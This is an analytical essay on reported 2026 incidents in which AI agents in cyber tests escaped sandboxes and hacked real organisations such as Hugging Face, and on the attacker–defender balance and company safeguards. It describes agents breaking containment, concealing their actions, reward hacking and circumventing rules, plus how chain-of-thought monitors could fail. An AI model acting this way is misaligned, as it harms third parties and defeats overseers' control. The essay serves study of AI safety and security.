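AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain whether the model knew it was lying to a real person. Chaos Labs' blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that Mythos 5 had noticed some coincidences between the simulated network and two unrelated developers, and had concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. The cover-up doesn't settle the question, because an agent that believed the maintainer was fictional would have had the same reason to hide what it had done.

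AISI had also made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Rogue, obedient or badly contained

| Tester | How the agents got online | Did they recognise that targets were real? | Time before the tester noticed | Victims |
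|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke through the isolation | Many did | Nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; customers of two other services |
| Anthropic | Connection left open by mistake | Two models did; one dismissed its suspicion | Up to about three months | Three organisations |
| Meta | Connection left open by mistake | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One company |
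| AISI | Connection allowed | Unclear | About three days | No harm found |

Hinton thought the incidents were likely just the beginning, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. He has good grounds for saying that agents are becoming able to escape, because in OpenAI's case the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws, and got out again after OpenAI had repaired the route they used before.

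Several specialists agree with Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who blames weak containment. Developers often run agents in containers, which separate programs from one another but let them share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that core can let an agent out of its container. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in the technology, says "Containers don't contain". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world entirely. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised in the same article that the company had not already been monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions.

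The computer scientist Cal Newport goes furthest, arguing that there was no rogue agent, because systems that attempt ExploitGym are meant to get round restrictions and hack into servers. He thinks the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

OpenAI was careless, but Newport's explanation doesn't cover what happened in May. The agent with the spreadsheet had no hacking task. Neither did another agent in training, which had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of its own machine and changed the record. OpenAI rewarded the model for this, and later found that such probing had become more common during a training run. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model learns to earn the reward by a method its trainers didn't intend. A stronger sandbox would have contained these agents, but they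 would still have tried to get out.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok but had cheated to complete its task. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. Justin Cappos of New York University said in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write his company's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

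Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with Woodward about the word "rogue". Hobbhahn thought it fitted an agent that strayed so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the agent had no malicious goals of its own. He also pointed out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. METR's later findings support Hobbhahn's view, since the agents were told to use one particular flaw and spent days trying to get round that rule.

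Woodward's description is much closer to Hinton's theory of subgoals than it sounds. Breaking into a company to cheat on a test is a good example of a subgoal, and it requires no rebellion or malice. The two men could describe the events of July in nearly the same way, though they disagree about what to call this behaviour and how much to fear it.

The agents' behaviour and their poor containment can both help explain the incidents. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares them to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community. An investigation of a chlorine leak, for example, would examine both the gas and the valve. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a gas, can look for weaknesses in its containment. Live Science likewise said OpenAI's models had considerable autonomy and faulted the company's security for failing to contain them.

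OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. This is the most convincing reading, and a damaging one for a company to admit. But OpenAI softened it by calling the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept because its own timeline shows that agents had been trying to get around their restrictions since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These incidents don't show how often agents misbehave, but they make an isolated accident less likely.

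Gomez and Hinton disagree mainly about future agents. If Gomez is right, careful engineering should be enough to contain agents, however capable they become. Hinton expects smarter agents to find flaws that careful engineers missed.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

To tell whether the agents escaped control or were badly contained, developers would need to count escape attempts, and to compare different models in the same sandbox or the same model under different conditions. A fall in break-ins would not be enough, because better sandboxes would reduce them even if agents tried to get out as often as before.

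OpenAI made one such comparison after the incident. It ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product, and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold. This counts against the idea that the agents had a fixed drive to escape, because better instructions and different software prevented most of this behavior without any change to the models' training. The result is less reassuring when many agents are running, because a hundredfold drop in July would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and an agent that finds a way out can tell the others.

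The impossible tasks also mattered. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. Developers could test the effect by removing the impossible tasks, or by rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck, as OpenAI now plans to do. But customers will also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, so agents need to be able to stop.

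Among the models AISI tested with internet access, Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. This difference suggests that poor containment was not the whole explanation, but the comparison is rough. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The faulty instructions may also have affected some models more than others.

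Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped after recognising a real target, as one would hope if training is improving. The company warns against concluding much from three separate incidents in different circumstances. A fair test would put old and new models in the same situation many times, with equally clear signs that the target is real. It would also have to account for models that behave well because they suspect a test. Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had decided they were fake, so a model's behaviour in an obvious simulation may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

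To test Hinton's larger claim, developers would have to try each new generation of models against defences that had contained the previous one. If Hinton is right, those defences will keep failing unless people keep rebuilding them, whereas a properly built sandbox should hold for several generations if Gomez is right. The summer's events are only weak evidence for Hinton. OpenAI put its rebuilt service online on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it two days later, but OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about without yet redesigning the sandbox, so this was not a proper test of Gomez's remedy.

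## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Defenders can use AI too, and many of them have more money to spend on it than the criminals they face, so better models don't automatically lead to more successful attacks. Egan reported that Hinton answered this objection in Las Vegas by saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. That is a good argument about repeated attacks, but it treats each attack as a single event, and most intrusions take many steps.

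### One success is enough

Suppose that every attempt to break into a network has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The defender stops a single attempt with probability 1 − p and stops all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Even if a defender stops 99% of attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.9% after 1,000.

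The idea that attackers have an advantage over defenders is much older than today's AI. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in a Brighton hotel in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Security specialists apply the same reasoning to computers and often call it the defender's dilemma. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a version that also accounts for the defender's greater resources. He imagined software with a million flaws, in which an attacker finds one flaw and a far richer defender finds 100,000. The defender still has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's flaw.

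*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, applies the argument to AI and also warns that automated attacks could be over before anyone can respond. It overstates the defender's task by describing it as crafting "a perfectly secure system", because a flaw does serious damage only if the attacker can use it to reach something valuable.

### An intruder has many steps to complete

The security profession's usual reply to the saying is that an intruder has to complete many steps unseen, while the defender needs to catch only one. In 2011, researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin gave this reply its best-known form, the "kill chain". They divided an intrusion into seven steps:

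1. researching the target
2. preparing the malicious software
3. delivering it
4. using a flaw to run it
5. installing it so that access lasts
6. opening a channel for remote control
7. doing what the intruder came to do, such as stealing data

Suppose the defender has a 50% chance of detecting and stopping the intruder at each step. An attempt gets through all seven steps with probability 0.5^7, or 1 in 128 (0.8%). The defence is strong against a single attempt, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 54% chance of getting in at least once, since 1 − (127/128)^100 ≈ 0.54.

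| Chance of detection at each step | Success in 1 attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.2% | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 20% |

AI therefore helps attackers by letting them easily repeat an attack many times, even if it is no better than a skilled person at any single step. A team of human experts would rarely have time for 100 serious attempts on one company, but a criminal can run 100 copies of an agent. Better detection also helps defenders a lot, because it applies at every step. If the chance of detection at each step rises from 50% to 70%, the attacker needs about 36 times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

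The example slightly overstates defenders' chances, because they can rarely see an intruder researching the target or preparing software elsewhere. If only five steps are visible, a single attempt has a 3.1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 96%.

Catching one step of an attack also isn't enough unless somebody acts on it and removes the intruder completely. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a test by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, whose red team attacks organisations with their permission to test them. The team used the same methods at the same time on a government services body and a water company. Staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. Staff at the other took no action, even though the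 red team stayed long enough to search their emails for signs that they had noticed it. The red team still took over the whole Windows network at both organisations and reached the systems each had named as its most sensitive.

### When attempts aren't independent

The formula exaggerates the value of repetition if the same obstacle stops every attempt. Suppose an attack never works on half of all networks and works 1.6% of the time on the rest. The average chance per attempt is still 0.8%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen network succeeds is only 40%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Similarly, the Toronto worm failed to get into some machines all week despite repeated attempts.

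Defenders also learn from failed attacks, which can reveal the attacker's tools and the weakness they targeted. If each failure made the next attempt 5% less likely to succeed, 100 attempts would have only about a 14% chance of producing at least one success, and more attempts would add almost nothing to that chance.

But attackers learn too. An agent can examine why an attempt failed and try something else, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. A criminal who doesn't care whom to rob can also spread 100 attempts over 100 companies. Each company then sees only one failure and learns little unless the companies share what they saw. The formula therefore fits criminals looking for any victim better than it fits a spy trying to get into one particular ministry.

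Missing one step of an attack can also make the later steps much harder to detect. An intruder who steals an administrator's password, for example, looks like an administrator from then on.

### A hardened network

AI can also raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the best evidence comes from tests on cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that a newer version solved that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Those networks had no defenders, and the models began with access to them.

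AISI's next big test, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder and imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) explains that the network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection against malicious software. AISI didn't plant a weakness for the models to find, although its earlier test networks contained one.

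The models began on a machine connected to the network, without a password for the company's systems. AISI gave them only the objective of recovering the scrambled form of the research area's administrator password, which would let them control the area's Windows computers.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
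| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it to last much longer. The models did original security research during the test, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

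GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is still far too large to be luck. Repeated runs are also very affordable, since 100 of them at Astra's median cost would total about $17,000.

Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI intended or than a real one would be. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small. Its lack of cloud services makes it less typical, but it was probably harder to attack because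 it had none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate.

The biggest limitation is that Zero Energy had no security team and no AI system responding to incidents, so it didn't test the counterargument that a defender needs to catch only one step of an attack. A typical run would have given an alert team 15 hours to notice something. But one of CISA's two organisations had a security team that never responded, so real networks can also lack effective defenders.

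Results on real software and hardware are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, which also runs tests for Anthropic and Meta, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the FrontierCyber challenges. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra could take over Zero Energy every time, but it failed most of the hard challenges on real systems. The NCSC nevertheless took the range results seriously and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in the same week.

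### How soon attackers get similar models

A criminal can't download GPT-6.2 Astra, and the public version has the safeguards that AISI turned off. It therefore matters a great deal how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

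AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch's figure comes from different tests and its range overlaps with AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. Open models seem to lag slightly more in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

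If downloadable models remain six to seven months behind the leading ones, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about June 2027, half a year before the deadline of Hinton's "Chernobyl" forecast. This is a simple extrapolation, and a model that matches Astra on an index may still do worse against a particular network. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, although criminals can rent it or steal access to it.

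Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI, a US government testing centre, also reported that the model had strong cyber abilities.

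### Who gains from finding flaws

Researchers who study this question use the term "offence-defence balance", which comes from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as a comparison of how much each side has to invest to win. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity and found that when both sides invest more, this can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

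A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose attackers and defenders each have an independent chance x of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, which are a share x(1 − x) of the total.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Share of flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
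| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Better tools help attackers until each side finds half of a program's flaws, and after that they help defenders. Andrew Ng's expectation that AI will eventually favour defenders fits this pattern. But Hinton's argument stays relevant even when the tools are very good. If a program has 100 flaws and both sides can find 99% of them, the attacker still has a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender has missed.

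Defenders found many more flaws in 2026. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had fixed over a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as crediting AI with making this work faster than ever.

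These totals are impressive, but we can't tell from them where the world is on the curve, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. A contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, avoided this problem by planting the flaws. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI found 77% of the planted flaws across 54 million lines of code and fixed 61% of the total, so about a fifth of the flaws it found remained unfixed. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

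### Fixes take time to arrive

The simple model also assumes that finding a flaw means fixing it everywhere, but a published fix can help attackers. They compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied how much AI speeds this up. An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public, unlike a zero-day.

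Exploiting software flaws used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry worm appeared 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. The model wrote working attacks for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and the rest within about 12 hours. The median wait between a fix becoming public and Firefox releasing it to users was 19 days. The researchers then gave the model 21 fixes for the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. It produced eight more attacks at an average cost of about $2,000. Each would give full control of a machine to an intruder who already had limited access.

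Microsoft's automatic service for organisations typically takes a week to offer a Windows update to 90% of a company's machines, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Many organisations are much slower. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test an update first in case it crashes their systems, and that installing it may mean switching something off. Factory controls and medical devices take especially long to update because their owners can do it only at fixed times or have to wait for the manufacturer.

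An attack on Firefox no longer requires a closed model. In a study for Epoch AI, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as they loaded. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. But the researchers had already spent over $100,000 on preparations and preliminary tests, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more for the first attack than for later ones.

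The Firefox experiment also supports the profession's argument about steps. The model couldn't reach the visitor's files using one published fix alone, because the browser's other protections blocked it. On the latest versions, GLM-5.3 got past them with a second flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. All the attacks on those versions had depended on that flaw, so the fix stopped them all. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, though the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from other models or better instructions.

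Both browsers now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, and suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can deliver them. Xiao and colleagues would also like programmers to write critical software in languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes. This would leave fewer flaws to repair, but rewriting old software takes years.

### Restricting strong models

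If defenders need time to install fixes, there is a good case for keeping the strongest models away from attackers for as long as possible. Defenders in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview from April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so they had a head start of about four months. That may be too short to update a hospital scanner, though a browser can be updated many times in that period.

Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders. In July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the logs of an attack that later turned out to come from OpenAI's agents. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction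 that happened*, Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards for the attacking agents, so the restrictions hampered only Hugging Face.

Uren (2026) argued in a June newsletter on the legal site Lawfare that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That goes too far if the gap is still six or seven months, because defenders can fix a great deal in that time. But the Hugging Face case shows that the design of a restriction matters, because a filter that blocks anything resembling an attack also blocks the people investigating one. An early-access programme for vetted defenders keeps most of the benefit of a head start, though it works best for organisations that join before they need help, since a victim in the middle of an attack can't wait for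 approval.

### Letting AI run the defence

Defenders could match the speed of AI attackers if they let AI respond without waiting for a person. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks this is much harder than automating an attack (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because its code runs or the hacked machine contacts the attacker, while a defending agent gets no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a mistake by a defending agent can shut down the system it is meant to protect. Chismon concluded that a person still has to weigh each defensive action, so defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do.

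An experiment with AI agents gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested agents in live contests in which each team attacks its opponents while defending its own identical system. Neither side had a statistically significant advantage once the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service running. The result counts against the idea that AI inherently favours attackers, at least when both sides have the same tools and defenders are alert. It doesn't prove that the two sides are equal, because the experiment could have missed a small difference.

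*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a more ambitious possibility, a "self-healing network" in which an organisation's own agents would find flaws in all the software it runs and patch them without waiting for the companies that made it. This could remove most of the delay that attackers now exploit. But the agents would have to change live systems without supervision, which Chismon considers unsafe for now. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services, and it still lists safe automation as an unsolved problem.

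Researchers haven't settled whether AI will help attackers or defenders more overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as an open question, partly because attackers can also use the tools that help defenders find flaws. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance.

The answer may also differ between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the more hopeful theoretical results assume defenders will invest. If an attacker invests something and the defender nothing, the attacker has the advantage whatever the technology. AI could therefore make a browser developer or a large bank safer while making a small water company with default passwords much easier to attack. In November, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved in the AI-assisted attacks it described were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing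 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Hinton's forecast of "lots of nasty cyberattacks" could come true through attacks on such neglected networks alone, even if AI helped the average defender more than the average attacker.

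## How well companies' safeguards and disclosures have held up

The companies have a reasonable case for being believed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves, and Google disclosed one of its own on 18 September. One of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

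Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's, because at least two of the three victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing. OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret for long, since Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and held evidence of it.

The companies can also point out that the break-ins happened in tests for which they had switched off safeguards, so the incidents show little about the products customers use. And they restrict access to their most capable hacking models. On 9 November, Anthropic announced two versions of one model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

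### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says its commercial safeguards would have caught what its agents did to Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes four kinds of safeguard that it tried out on the incident afterwards:

| Safeguard | How it works | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Detect and block dangerous hacking requests | Would have flagged the models' high-risk answers |
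| Standing instructions and product software | Tell the agent to stay within bounds | Cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
| Automatic reviewer | A second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Reads agents' working notes and actions, and alerts staff | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

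The filters are the least relevant of the four. They would have flagged even a well-behaved agent, because the exercise was to hack something. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, cites similar filters that hindered Hugging Face's investigation. It argues for putting more effort into responsible use and less into making models safe, because there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe. The hammer comparison fits misuse better than it fits July's attack, which nobody was directing.

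The result for the monitor is more impressive, but OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied. OpenAI writes that for its investigation it used what it had learned from the attack to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. If the system it now uses was improved in the same way, it was tested on behaviour it had already been adapted to detect. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen.

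False alarms also matter, because staff tired from checking them might start to dismiss alerts, including real ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company runs 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert about one in 1,000 of them. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, and checking them at half an hour each would take 50 hours.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after receiving one in June. So even if a monitor would have alerted staff a day early, that might not have prevented the attack.

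Most of the attack came from a research prototype rather than a product. Companies run their newest models internally before selling them, so safeguards that cover only products don't apply to those models when people know least about them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI accepts this last point. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For its Astra models, which it thinks may have critical hacking abilities, the rule also covers all other tool use.

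OpenAI is also rebuilding its sandboxes on the assumption that agents will break part of them. According to its technical report, each high-risk agent will run on a separate virtual machine behind two independent sets of network controls, so an agent that defeats one set should still be blocked by the other. The redesign responds directly to the July incident, in which agents escaped through a single shared service.

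In its most promising reform, OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, much as Hinton's proposed approval system would for new products. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

Some of the changes delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused one stage of training for its latest models and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Axios reported that it had also delayed the release of Astra. These delays make OpenAI's concern easier to believe, but they don't show that the new controls work. OpenAI has described the controls itself and has mostly done its own evaluation of them.

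OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and passed the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That page is a machine-written summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence. A reorganisation needn't weaken the work, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for it.

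### Anthropic's delay and pause

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that pretraining was moved from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

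Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These claims can both be true, because a company that delays can lose much of its lead while its competitors carry on. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it does very little to slow AI.

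Outsiders can learn more about the safeguards from the pause on releases. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, which gives it a strong incentive to launch new products, yet it has in effect said that its filters aren't good enough for the next ones. Attackers had already got round its safeguards in the espionage campaign that Guan and colleagues cite. Fable 5.2, released three weeks before the announcement, remains on sale.

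Anthropic has also acknowledged limits in its ability to detect misbehaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that his team at the company is building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on these tools, but Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An unreliable monitor can still be useful as one of several. If two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous behaviour and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. But the misses may not be independent, because an agent clever enough to fool one monitor may well fool the other.

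Outside critics judge the safeguards harshly. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low, but he concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice.

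The two judgements are consistent if Mowshowitz is describing products and Hobbs is describing laboratories. In ordinary products, safeguards seem to prevent most bad behaviour by agents, although much of the evidence comes from the companies. They are less dependable against people who try to defeat them. Inside the laboratories they failed badly this summer, mostly because companies had left them off or had no good plan for responding to alerts. None of this shows that safeguards would work against much more capable agents, which are Hinton's main worry.

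### What outsiders were allowed to see

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, which few companies would have done. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings that staff failed to act on in May and June. The public knows about those mistakes because OpenAI disclosed them in its own report. It deserves credit for that, but no independent investigator has said whether it disclosed them all.

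Relations with METR then became part of a dispute over three dismissals. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said, without giving details, that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

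The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

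Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control information about its security flaws, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Each side also has an obvious interest in its own version. OpenAI hasn't published the investigation, so outsiders can't check whether the three broke the rules or whether the company enforces those rules equally against people who share information for other reasons.

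The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals will discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety, and that effect doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who remembers Korbak's account may well hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. In the 2024 open letter that Hinton endorsed, AI company employees asked for protection against retaliation in this kind of situation.

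The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Anthropic has made the same promise, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have started work there. These monitors could see much more than METR saw in six days. But the arrangement is voluntary at both companies, so either company can still narrow or end it.

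### What the law requires

Hinton's demand in Las Vegas was fairly modest: the law should make companies test powerful systems before release and give the government the results. Several governments now have rules of some kind:

| Rule | Who checks | What companies disclose | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State officials, mostly after the event | Safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
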